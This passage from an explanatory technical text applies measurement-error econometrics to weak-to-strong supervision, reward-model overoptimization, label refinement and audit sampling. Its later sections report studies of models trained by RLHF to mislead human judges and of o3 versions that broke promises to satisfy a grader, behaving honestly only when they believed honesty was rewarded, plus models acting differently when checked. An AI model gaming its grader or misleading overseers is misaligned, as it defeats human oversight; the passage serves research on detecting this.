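In the first test, supervisor and student were both linear classifiers that answered science questions using the frozen features of one language model. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. Trained on those answers, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When random flips at the same error rate replaced the supervisor's mistakes, the student was much more accurate than its labels. When the labels contained both the supervisor's mistakes and random flips, the student was roughly as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.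 It had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the regression result predicts.

In the second test, which used full fine-tuning, the researchers started from true labels and flipped just enough of them to match a weak model's accuracy. They flipped labels either at random, on the longest or shortest prompts, or on the cases where a well-trained strong model was most or least sure. The results varied widely with this choice. When the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training.

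The third test made copying trivial by adding a sentence to each prompt that stated the weak model's answer and asked the student what it thought. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

This last result shows a limit of the econometric condition. The text already determined the weak model's label, so the extra sentence gave the student no new information and left E[e | X] unchanged. It changed only how hard the label was to work out. That difficulty would not affect a regression with unlimited data and a fully flexible form, but it almost entirely determined what the student learned in fine-tuning.

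### Short training and scarce labels

Regression theory describes the weights a student reaches if training runs to convergence, but fine-tuning usually stops earlier. Gradient descent learns the features with the largest scale first. Suppose the student with features a + b and c starts with both weights at zero, and pretraining has made quality so prominent that the weight on a + b approaches its final value ten times as fast as the weight on c (length).

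| Training time | Weight on a + b | Weight on c | Squared error on the labels | Squared error on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 2.39 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 2.05 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.64 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The student's error against the truth falls and then rises again, as it did in the preference experiments, while its error against the labels keeps falling. The label error therefore can't be used to decide when to stop training.

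A shortage of labels can protect the student in the same way. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a supervisor and a student that are both linear regressions with the same inputs, trained to completion without regularization. The student still beats the supervisor if the number of labels it receives is in an intermediate range or, in some conditions, in either of two separate ranges.

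A simplified example shows why. Suppose the truth is a sum of four independent parts with mean squares of 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.05, and the supervisor's error adds 0.5 to each, for a total of 2. Assume that a student with m labels copies the m largest parts, errors included, and misses the rest. With no labels, its mean squared error is 5.3. With one label it is 1.8, which is 1.3 from the missing parts plus 0.5 from the supervisor's error. With two it is 1.3, with three 1.55, and with four 2, because the student now copies the supervisor exactly. The error rises after the second label because the third and fourth parts each add more noise (0.5) than signal (0.25 and 0.05).

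Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the student more features than the supervisor. Depending on the conditions, either the number of labels must again stay within limits, or the student must have more than a certain number of features, in which case extra labels only help. The filtering comes from whichever is scarcer, labels or features. They cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues that showed a similar pattern in language models trained on another model's outputs. Beyond some point, more labels eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was far larger than its supervisor.

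### Does imitation return in the limit?

With unlimited data, plain training on a weak model's labels should make the student a perfect copy of that model. If a student does better than its supervisor only because it is too weak, or has too little data, to copy it, then better models and more data will remove the advantage.

This is hard to fault as a statement about the limit. A copy of a human supervisor would leave out moods and slips but keep every habit that can be predicted from the text. Developers choose how long to train and on how many labels, so they need never reach the limit, but the table above shows that they cannot find the right stopping point from the supervisor's labels.

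Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes within the range that Burns and colleagues tested, which also seems to count against the argument. But the amount of data was limited, and human errors may be easier for a pretrained model to copy than a small model's errors. If so, the test that put the supervisor's answer in the prompt suggests that a student would improve little on its supervisor.

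A better reply is to change the student's objective, as the confidence loss does. A perfect copy of the supervisor then need not have the lowest loss, so the argument about the limit does not hold as stated. In practice, the method recovered little of the gap once copying the supervisor was trivial. A larger weight on the confidence term might help, though the student would then rely even more on its initial predictions.

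How soon a student copies its supervisor's errors depends on how prominent those errors are among the student's features. The regression results take those features as given, so they predict what the student will copy once it has fully used them, but not how long a new feature takes to form during fine-tuning.

### When the supervisor learned from a different mix of cases

When a supervisor is itself a model, random noise in its training labels leads it to learn fixed mistakes, which it then repeats in the labels it writes for the student. Error that was classical for the supervisor can therefore be non-classical for the student.

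Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, work out when the student escapes these errors. In a typical case, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and most of the photographs show water birds over water and land birds over land. The exceptions form a minority group. Let the minority's share be s₁ in the data that trained the supervisor, s₂ in the data that the supervisor labels for the student, and s₃ in the test data. In the simplest version of their model, the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of labels. Their errors are then proportional to

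$$\text{supervisor: } p + (s_3 - s_1)^2 R, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + (s_2 - s_1)^2 R,$$

where R measures how different the groups look to the supervisor, and p, which is at least 2, measures how complicated the supervisor's representation of them is.

The student's error is always lower than the supervisor's when s₂ equals s₁, but it can be higher when the two shares differ, even with unlimited labels. For example, if s₁ = 0.4, s₂ = 0.1, s₃ = 0.5, p = 2 and R = 20, the supervisor's error is 2.2 and the student's is 2.8. With s₂ = 0.4, the student's error would have been 1.

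This student cannot represent the groups as the supervisor does, so it learns the supervisor's answers averaged over the cases it sees. That average is most reliable when the mix of cases matches the one the supervisor learned from, just as a fitted regression line is most precise at the average of the data.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in four image datasets, testing up to ten pairs of pretrained models on each. More balanced student data helped when the supervisor had learned from balanced data, but it shrank the student's advantage when the supervisor had learned from very unbalanced data. A developer who balances the student's data but not the supervisor's may therefore lose some of that advantage.

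They also tried a remedy that needs no information about the groups. After the usual training, they retrained the student on its most confident cases, with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a label less than log loss does. Accuracy rose in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and type of imbalance, and the average relative improvement was 4% to 12%, depending on the dataset. For the bird photographs, the worst-served group improved by 21%.

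Selecting confident cases helped partly because it removed many minority cases, which brought the student's mix of cases back towards the supervisor's. This is somewhat concerning because the supervisor still lacks experience with minority cases.

### Rewriting the labels

A developer can have the strong model rewrite the supervisor's labels before training on them. In this method, called *label refinement*, the strong model reads some examples with weak labels and then writes a new label for each case. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) ask whether refinement leads to the right answers as data accumulates.

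One analysis assumes that a strong model has several ways of answering, called latent concepts, and that alignment changes only how often it uses each one. It might, for instance, answer some questions with careful reasoning and others with a quick guess. The weak labels are examples of the right concept, badly executed. Refinement replaces them with labels generated from the strong model's own version of the concept, which removes the bad execution. However, the strong model has to infer the concept from the weak examples, and it sometimes infers the wrong one.

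With two concepts, the effect is the same as constant error rates in yes-or-no labels. If the aligned model should reason carefully 90% of the time, and the strong model mistakes each concept for the other 20% of the time, the refined labels show careful reasoning in only 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74% of cases. More data does not close this gap, so refinement is inconsistent. Somerstep and colleagues prove that training on the weak labels is also inconsistent, even when they are combined with data from the original strong model, because both sources are biased. In their experiment with school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models' answers, and refinement did worse than training on high-quality answers.

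They do describe a procedure that is consistent in their model, which undoes the mixing of concepts mathematically, much as the correction by Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton does for mislabelled outcomes. They call it idealized and doubt that it is practical for tasks like mathematical reasoning. An inconsistent procedure can still be useful. If the model used careful reasoning in 30% of cases before, 74% would be a large improvement.

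### Choosing which labels to trust

A developer can also discard the labels that are probably wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to use a supervisor's internal state at the end of its answer to predict whether the answer is correct. They train the network on a benchmark with known answers, apply it to a different benchmark in the same format, and then train the student only on the labels the network rates highest.

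For multiple-choice questions, 98% of the selected labels were correct, so the student had few mistakes to copy. The table shows accuracy averaged over five benchmarks.

| | OLMo2-1B supervising OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-0.6B supervising Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Student, random selection of weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Student, most trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
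| Student, true labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

The trusted labels did significantly better than true labels in one of eight pairs of models, and five pairs showed no significant difference. In mathematics, labels from a supervisor that solved 4% of the test problems raised a student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%, compared with 27.4% for true labels. A random selection of the same supervisor's labels already raised it to 26.0%.

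The first column also shows a weakness of PGR. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure improvement from the student's accuracy before training, and by that measure the randomly selected labels recovered 12% of what true labels would have added. PGR starts from the supervisor's accuracy instead, and would be 0.83. But it would have been 0.81 before the student was trained on any labels, so nearly all of that score comes from pretraining. A developer who wants to know whether the labels helped should also test the student before this training.

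Trust functions need true labels for a related task, and they became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Even within one format, only 69% of the labels they selected were right on a set of very hard mathematics problems. A network that learns to recognize mistakes on one benchmark may also miss a cue that misleads the supervisor only on a new benchmark. If the supervisor overrates long answers only on the new benchmark, the earlier examples would not have taught the network to distrust those ratings.

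## When the supervisor grades the student's own outputs

In reinforcement learning, a student model produces an output, a supervisor scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more common. The true outcome Y is now the quality of the student's output, and the reported label W is its score.

A school can hide word counts from a model that marks essays, but a model that writes essays controls their length. The student can learn to produce any feature of an essay that sways the teacher. Choosing outputs by their scores does some harm even if the teacher's errors are classical.

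### Picking the best of 100

Suppose the student writes 100 essays and the school keeps the one with the highest score. Let quality Y and error e be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score W = Y + e then has variance 2 and standard deviation √2.

The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average. (For N draws, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper bound of √(2 log N), which is 3.03 here.) The winning score is therefore about √2 × 2.51 = 3.55 on average. To find how much of that is quality, we can use a formula from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which for means of zero is

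$$E[Y \mid W = w] = w \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

With equal variances, the fraction is one half. The winning essay has an expected quality of 1.77 and an expected error of 1.77.

| Essays to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Winner's average error | Average quality if the school could choose by quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
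| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The error in the selected essay's score grows with the number of essays, because the school looks only at the essay with the highest score, and a high score is partly luck. The average error over all 100 essays is still zero, and in a regression with the scores as the outcome, it would average out as the number of essays grew. The fraction in the formula is the one that attenuates a slope when a regressor contains classical error. It appears here because the school is using the noisy score to predict quality, which makes the score the regressor instead of the outcome.

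The school loses 0.74 in quality compared with a perfect choice, and it overestimates the winner by 1.77. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that regret, the loss from not choosing the best option, depends on which option was chosen, not on its estimated value. The school can therefore ignore the overestimate if it only wants a good essay, but not if it reports the winning score as evidence of progress.

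Economists call the overestimate the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

Developers face the same problem when they keep only the changes to a model that improve its test results. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes the model one point worse, measured with noise that has a standard deviation of one point. The test shows an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, developers see an average gain of about half a point, which overstates the true effect of the change by 1.53 points.

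Best-guess error can bias a regression when the guesses are the outcome, but choosing the highest guess causes no overestimate, as long as the essays are like those the teacher had in mind when guessing. If the teacher knew how noisy their impressions were and halved every score, the same essay would win, but its average score would be 1.77, which is correct.

The spread of the error also matters more than it did in regression, because selecting by score favours work that is hard to judge. Suppose the average error is zero on all topics, but its variance is 1 for familiar topics and 4 for obscure ones. A score of 4 is then about seven times as common among essays on obscure topics as among those on familiar ones, but the expected quality of an essay with that score is only 0.8 if the topic is obscure, compared with 2 if it is familiar.

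### Errors the student can learn to cause

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in programs that mark a student model's answers right or wrong. An error is *random* if it is independent of the question and the response once we know whether the response is correct, and *systematic* if it depends on some property of the response. A student can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one.

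Random errors mainly slow training down. They multiply the training signal by one minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, the same factor by which constant error rates compress learned probabilities. Systematic errors can do more than slow training. In controlled experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that training could be slow, stop improving or break down, depending on the type of error. A verifier's overall error rate therefore does not reliably predict how training on it will go.

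Random errors by human graders can become systematic when a reward model replaces the graders. The reward model fits some of the noise in its training labels and then gives the same output the same mistaken score every time, so the student can learn from the error.

To see how training can lower quality, suppose an essay of L hundred words deserves a score of 4 − (L − 5)²/8, which is highest at 500 words. The teacher adds an undeserved quarter point for each hundred words above 400 and subtracts a quarter point for each hundred below.

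| Length in words | Deserved score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| 400 | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| 500 | 4.00 | 4.25 |
| 600 | 3.88 | 4.38 |

A student that starts with 300-word essays and follows the teacher's scores will improve until its essays reach 500 words and then get worse, though the teacher's scores rise throughout.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports this pattern with reward models, where the true score rose and then fell as optimization continued. Independent noise like that in the best-of-100 example cannot explain the fall, because with such noise the expected true score always rises with the reported score. The reward models must have had some other kind of error, or noise with a different distribution.

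### When a treatment changes the reports

Economists meet a similar problem in experiments that rely on what participants say about themselves. Let T be 1 for people who receive a treatment and 0 for the control group. The difference in average reports is

$$E[W \mid T=1] - E[W \mid T=0] = \text{true effect} + \big(E[e \mid T=1] - E[e \mid T=0]\big).$$

Random assignment makes the groups alike before the experiment, but it does not stop the treatment from changing how people report.

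*Cash or Condition?* (Baird, McIntosh and Özler, 2011) studied payments to the families of schoolgirls in Malawi. One group received money only if the girl attended school at least 80% of the time, another received it unconditionally, and a control group received nothing. The table shows how many more terms, out of six, girls in each payment group were enrolled than girls in the control group.

| Source of the enrolment data | Unconditional payments | Conditional payments |
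|---|---|---|
| Girls' own reports | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Teachers' reports | 0.23 | 0.54 |

The two sources rank the programmes in opposite orders. To find out which was right, Baird and colleagues compared both with attendance ledgers. In one term of 2009, 17% of the girls in the control group who said they were enrolled had never attended. The figure was about the same among girls who received unconditional payments, but 9 percentage points lower among those who received conditional ones. Teachers over-reported far less, and their over-reporting did not differ significantly between the groups.

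Only 325 girls had legible ledgers for this comparison, but test results are also consistent with the teachers' account. English scores rose significantly with conditional payments but not with unconditional ones.

Özler explains the difference in the World Bank's *You are in school. Or, so you say…*. The programme had already checked the attendance of girls who received conditional payments and paid them accordingly, so they had little reason to exaggerate. The others probably gave the answer they thought an interviewer wanted. Baird and Özler (2012), in *Examining the reliability of self-reported data on school participation*, conclude that researchers who rely only on self-reports can seriously underestimate what such programmes achieve.

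American experiments with a negative income tax are a closer parallel to training, because the participants gained from the error. Families received payments that shrank as their earnings rose, so they, unlike the control group, had a reason to report less than they earned. Burtless, who reviewed the experiments, describes checks against earnings records from the unemployment insurance system. In those records, the apparent fall in earnings disappeared entirely in Gary, Indiana, and a fall of about 18% in wives' reported earnings virtually disappeared in Seattle and Denver.

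Treatments don't always distort reports in the expected way. Blattman, Jamison and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the measurement error*, checked a survey of men in Liberia who had been offered cash, therapy, both or neither. Local researchers spent several days with some of the men to gain their trust. Under-reporting of most sensitive behaviours was low and unrelated to treatment. Every group under-reported spending, but the control group did so most.

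Training is the model's treatment. If the same supervisor scores the model's outputs before and after training, the measured improvement is the true improvement plus any change in the supervisor's average error.

### People judging a trained model

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both parts in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, with rewards meant to imitate human judgments. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

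One version of the question-answering model was trained with a reward model made for the task, and another with a general reward model based on chatbot users' preferences. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Human error rate before | Human error rate after | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
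|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, human judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. The judges spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong ones misled people far less often.

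These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and the rewards unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead. The error rates may still show what can happen when a reward is badly flawed, but they are weak evidence about ordinary training.

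### Models that follow the grader

A student could exploit a supervisor's errors by repeating what scored well, without representing the supervisor. It could also learn to predict what the supervisor will reward and aim for that, much like the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues described. These two kinds of student are hard to tell apart during training, and both look well-behaved whenever the supervisor is right.

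Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a test for the second in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. If a model follows the grader, its two copies should behave differently, each doing what it believes the grader rewards.

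In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. A second honesty test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers and an invented EU law, while preferences among the other three changed comparatively little.

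The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and smaller and less certain on the other two. The documents may also have favoured one party in ways nobody noticed. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users often appeared to favour the grader slightly. The results come from coding tasks and versions of o3 that had no safety training, so they don't show how often released models behave this way.

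The 9% is as worrying for a developer as the 87%, because the late version looked honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A good result on an honesty test may therefore depend on what the model believes about the test.

### What a developer can do

One remedy is to have a *fresh supervisor*, whose scores played no part in the selection, score the winner again. If the two supervisors' errors are independent, the second score is right on average. But supervisors often make some of the same errors. Suppose half the error variance in the best-of-100 example comes from a taste that all supervisors share. The winner's quality is still 1.77, but a fresh supervisor will give it 2.66 on average, so the second score removes only half of the overestimate. A supervisor also stops being fresh once the student trains on its scores.

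Second opinions can also improve the choice itself. Marking more essays once was better than marking fewer essays twice for estimating a slope, but the reverse holds for choosing a winner. With 200 marks available, the highest-scoring of 200 essays marked once has an average quality of 1.94, while the highest-scoring of 100 essays marked twice, by teachers with independent errors, has an average quality of 2.05. If scores for some kinds of output are noisier than others, the developer can also lower those scores to allow for the uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* studies this kind of pessimistic selection as a way to limit the exploitation of reward models.

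Another remedy is to use outcomes that the student cannot influence except by doing the work well, as economists did with school ledgers and employers' earnings records. A developer might run a program on tests the student has never seen, or wait to see whether a forecast comes true. Such records may measure only part of what matters. A model can match the answer key through faulty reasoning, and *Checking the Checkers* counts rewarding such an answer as an error if the aim is to teach sound reasoning. Much of what people want from a model, such as good advice, may have no such record.

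Collecting the record can also change behaviour. Baird and colleagues decided against spot checks of attendance because girls receiving unconditional payments might have thought they had to attend school to be paid. A model may likewise behave differently when it detects a check.

Finally, the developer can repeat the audit as the student's outputs change. An error rate measured before training describes the supervisor's judgment of the old outputs. In the programming experiment, people accepted 30% of wrong programs before the student was trained and 48% afterward, so the earlier rate would have been a large underestimate. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing versions of a model during training as well as after release.

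An audit's accuracy depends on the auditor's judgment. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check outputs are also human, and that whatever misleads the supervisors may mislead them. More time, better tools and independent records all help, but none guarantees that the auditor will notice an error that the student has learned to make convincing.

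## Checking and correcting with a small set of trusted labels

An *audit sample* is a small random set of cases for which the developer obtains the true outcome. It is expensive, but it provides information that no number of supervisor labels can.

### Why the supervisor's labels are not enough

With enough labels, a developer can work out the average label at each value of the inputs. That average is the sum of the average true outcome and the average error, and the labels don't show how to split it. For any function h(X),

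$$E[W \mid X] = \big(E[Y \mid X] + h(X)\big) + \big(E[e \mid X] - h(X)\big),$$

so moving h from the error to the truth leaves the data unchanged. The teacher who favours long essays produces a slope of 0.75 points per hundred words. The labels fit equally well if essays deserve 0.5 of that and the teacher adds 0.25, or if they deserve all of it. More labels only estimate the 0.75 more precisely.

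Adding supervisors doesn't solve the problem. Li and Cai point out that disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ but not what error they share. In their example, each case has three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. One supervisor's label is 2u + z + v and the other's is −2u + z − v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from the first supervisor and −2u + z from the second. The truth is either u/2 + v or its negative, −u/2 − v.

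| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| First supervisor's squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Squared error of a student trained on its labels | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Second supervisor's squared error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Squared error of a student trained on its labels | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight on the first supervisor in a mixture | 5/8 | 3/8 |

The inputs, labels and trained students are the same in both worlds, but the right decisions are opposite. The first supervisor's student is worse than its supervisor in one world and better in the other. Without true outcomes, the safest mixture gives both supervisors equal weight and has a squared error of 0.25 in either world. One accurate trusted label would distinguish the two worlds.

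Some methods estimate errors from labels alone, but they replace the missing information with an assumption. For example, the correction by Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton assumes constant error rates.

### Running an audit

1. **Draw the cases at random** from those on which the developer will use the student. The developer can sample some kinds of case more heavily, but must record each case's chance of selection and weight it by the inverse of that chance.
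2. **Obtain the true outcome.** Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, define the target as the measurement a researcher would make if time and money were no constraint. For essays, this might be the score that several experienced readers agree on after careful discussion. They should not see the teacher's score first.
3. **Compute the error,** e = W − Y, for each case.
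4. **Regress the error on the student's inputs.** As Sanford and colleagues explain, the coefficients estimate the bias that the labels will cause in a regression on the same inputs.
5. **Look for patterns that a straight line would miss.** The average error in each fifth of the length distribution would reveal a teacher who overrates both very short and very long essays.

A student that reads the whole text has far too many inputs for step 4. The developer can instead regress the error on a short list of suspected cues, or train a second model to predict the error from the text. If the second model predicts the error on held-out audited cases better than the average error does, the student could learn some of the error too.

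For yes-or-no labels, the developer should compare false-positive and false-negative rates across groups. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) did this for the health programme that used spending as a proxy for medical need. Across all patients, the false-positive rate was 37% and the false-negative rate was 38%. Among patients enrolled in the programme, the rates were 64% and 13%. Closer medical supervision probably raised their spending at any given level of need. Decisions based on one model can therefore change the errors in the labels used to train the next model.

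### How many cases

Suppose the undeserved credit for an input is δ per unit. To detect it with 80% probability in a test at the 5% level, the audit needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_e^2}{\delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

cases, where σ²ₑ is the variance of the error that remains after the regression. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80%. If the error and the input both have a standard deviation of 1, a slope of 0.1 takes about 785 cases. Detecting a slope half as large takes four times as many.

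A large bias takes far fewer labels to detect. The teacher who adds a quarter point per hundred words makes random errors with a variance of 0.5, and essay length has a variance of 2, so a little over 30 essays would be enough to detect the bias. In Sanford and colleagues' simulated forest maps, detecting the bias of 0.025 took more than 2,500 labelled points.

Testing many cues requires more cases, because some cues will seem to matter by chance. If the developer tests 20 cues and divides the 5% significance level among them, detecting a slope of 0.1 takes about 1,500 cases instead of 785.

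### What a null result does not show

An audit of 100 cases would detect a slope of 0.1 only about 17% of the time, so failing to detect a slope would be weak evidence that there is none. A confidence interval is more informative than a test result. With 785 cases, it extends about 0.07 on either side of the estimate, and the developer can judge whether a bias as large as the interval allows would matter.

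Even a precise null result covers only the patterns the developer tested and the kind of cases in the sample. It also depends on the trusted labels. Let T = Y + τ be the trusted label, where τ is its own error. The audit then measures

$$E[W - T \mid X] = E[e \mid X] - E[\tau \mid X].$$

If τ is classical for the inputs, the audit needs more cases but still gives the right slopes. If the trusted readers also favour long essays, the audit misses the part of the teacher's error that they share. Suppose they add 0.1 undeserved points per hundred words and the teacher adds 0.25. The audit then estimates a bias of 0.15, and correcting for it leaves the other 0.1.

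Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, measured this problem using about 116,000 Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had rated for personal attacks. They regressed attacks on whether the editor was logged in, among other variables. They treated a consensus estimated from a separate panel of crowdworkers as the truth, and it gave a coefficient of −1.42.

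| Labels used | Bias | How often the 95% interval contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's labels, uncorrected | 0.387 | 0% |
| Classifier's labels, corrected with two annotators' combined votes | 0.334 | 0% |
| Classifier's labels, corrected with adjudicated labels only | 0.005 | 93.5% |
| Classifier's labels, corrected with both annotators' and adjudicated labels | 0.009 | 97.5% |

Correcting with ordinary annotators' labels removed little of the bias. From their simulations, Chew and Williams conclude that majority votes fail because annotators tend to make the same mistakes on hard items. Their method sends a random part of the audit sample to an adjudicator, uses the adjudicator's labels to correct the annotators' labels, and then uses the corrected labels to correct the classifier's. This reduced the typical error of the estimate by about 15% here compared with using the adjudicated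 labels alone, but by almost nothing in a simulation with poor annotators and few adjudicated cases.

The adjudicated labels in this experiment matched the truth by construction. Chew and Williams confirm that their method inherits any bias a real adjudicator has. They also recommend sending the adjudicator some cases on which the annotators agree, since otherwise nobody would discover mistakes the annotators share.

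### Subtracting the estimated error

The simplest correction subtracts the audit's estimate of the bias from the slope in the supervisor's labels:

$$\hat\beta_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\beta_W - \hat\gamma,$$

where γ̂ is the slope from regressing the error on the input in the audit sample. Suppose the teacher has marked thousands of essays, giving a slope of 0.75, and the school audits five of them.

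| Length in words | Trusted score | Teacher's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 400 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 600 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 700 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |

The essay lengths, in hundreds of words, differ from their mean by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying each difference by its essay's error and adding the products gives 1 − 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + 2 = 3. The squared differences add up to 10, so γ̂ is 3/10 = 0.3. The corrected slope is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45, compared with a true slope of 0.5. A real audit would use the same arithmetic but need more than five essays.

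Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, trace this approach to work from the 1990s, including Bound and Krueger's comparison of reported earnings with official records. In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues revived it for labels from machine learning models with *prediction-powered inference*. Sanford and colleagues note that the subtraction above is a special case of prediction-powered inference. Carlson and Dell's recent framework for data extracted from text and images belongs to the same tradition.

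The school could also ignore the teacher and use only the trusted scores, which give a slope of 0.4 here. When the teacher has marked very many essays, the variance of the corrected slope is about σ²ₑ/(n Var(X)), where n is the number of essays in the audit. The variance of the slope from trusted scores alone is σ²ᵤ/(n Var(X)), where σ²ᵤ is the variance of deserved scores among essays of the same length. The corrected slope is therefore more precise only if the teacher's unpredictable errors vary less than deserved scores do among essays of the same length. For this teacher both variances are 0.5, so the two methods are about equally precise.

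A compromise does better than both. The corrected slope can be written as

$$\hat\beta_{T} + \lambda\,(\hat\beta_{W,\text{all}} - \hat\beta_{W,\text{audit}}),$$

where the three slopes come from the trusted scores, all the teacher's scores, and the teacher's scores on the audited essays. Setting λ to 1 gives the subtraction and setting it to 0 ignores the teacher. In this example the best value is 0.5, which halves the variance, as doubling the audit would. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes an estimator that learns a similar parameter from the data, so that it relies less on poor labels.

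### Correcting the training data

Subtraction corrects a coefficient. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, correct the labels themselves. They first train a model g to predict the trusted label from the cheap label and other information. Each case then gets the new label

$$\tilde Y = g + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(Y - g),$$

where R is 1 for audited cases and 0 for the rest, and π is the case's chance of being audited. Suppose π is 5%, g predicts a score of 4.2, and the essay deserves 4.0. If the school audits the essay, its new label is 4.2 − 0.2/0.05 = 0.2. If not, the label stays at 4.2. The average over the two possibilities is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 4.2 = 4.0, which is correct.

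This works even if g is a poor model, as long as π is known and never zero and the trusted labels are correct. But the new labels vary a lot, especially when π is small. They suit a regression with a few inputs better than a large neural network, which might memorize the extreme labels. If the student is a large network, the school could instead estimate the error as a function of one or two cues and subtract that estimate from the student's predictions.

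For yes-or-no labels with constant error rates, the developer can correct the loss function. Let ℓ₁ be the student's loss on a case if the answer is yes, and ℓ₀ its loss if the answer is no. With a false-positive rate of a₀ and a false-negative rate of a₁, the corrected losses are

$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-a_0)\,\ell_1 - a_1\,\ell_0}{1-a_0-a_1}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-a_1)\,\ell_0 - a_0\,\ell_1}{1-a_0-a_1}.$$

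The student uses the first when the supervisor's label is yes and the second when it is no. The average over the supervisor's mistakes equals the loss on the true label. For the code reviewer who misses 40% of files with bugs and never raises a false alarm, a file marked clean keeps its ordinary loss, ℓ₀. A file marked as having a bug gets (ℓ₁ − 0.4ℓ₀)/0.6, which gives reported bugs extra weight to make up for the missed ones.

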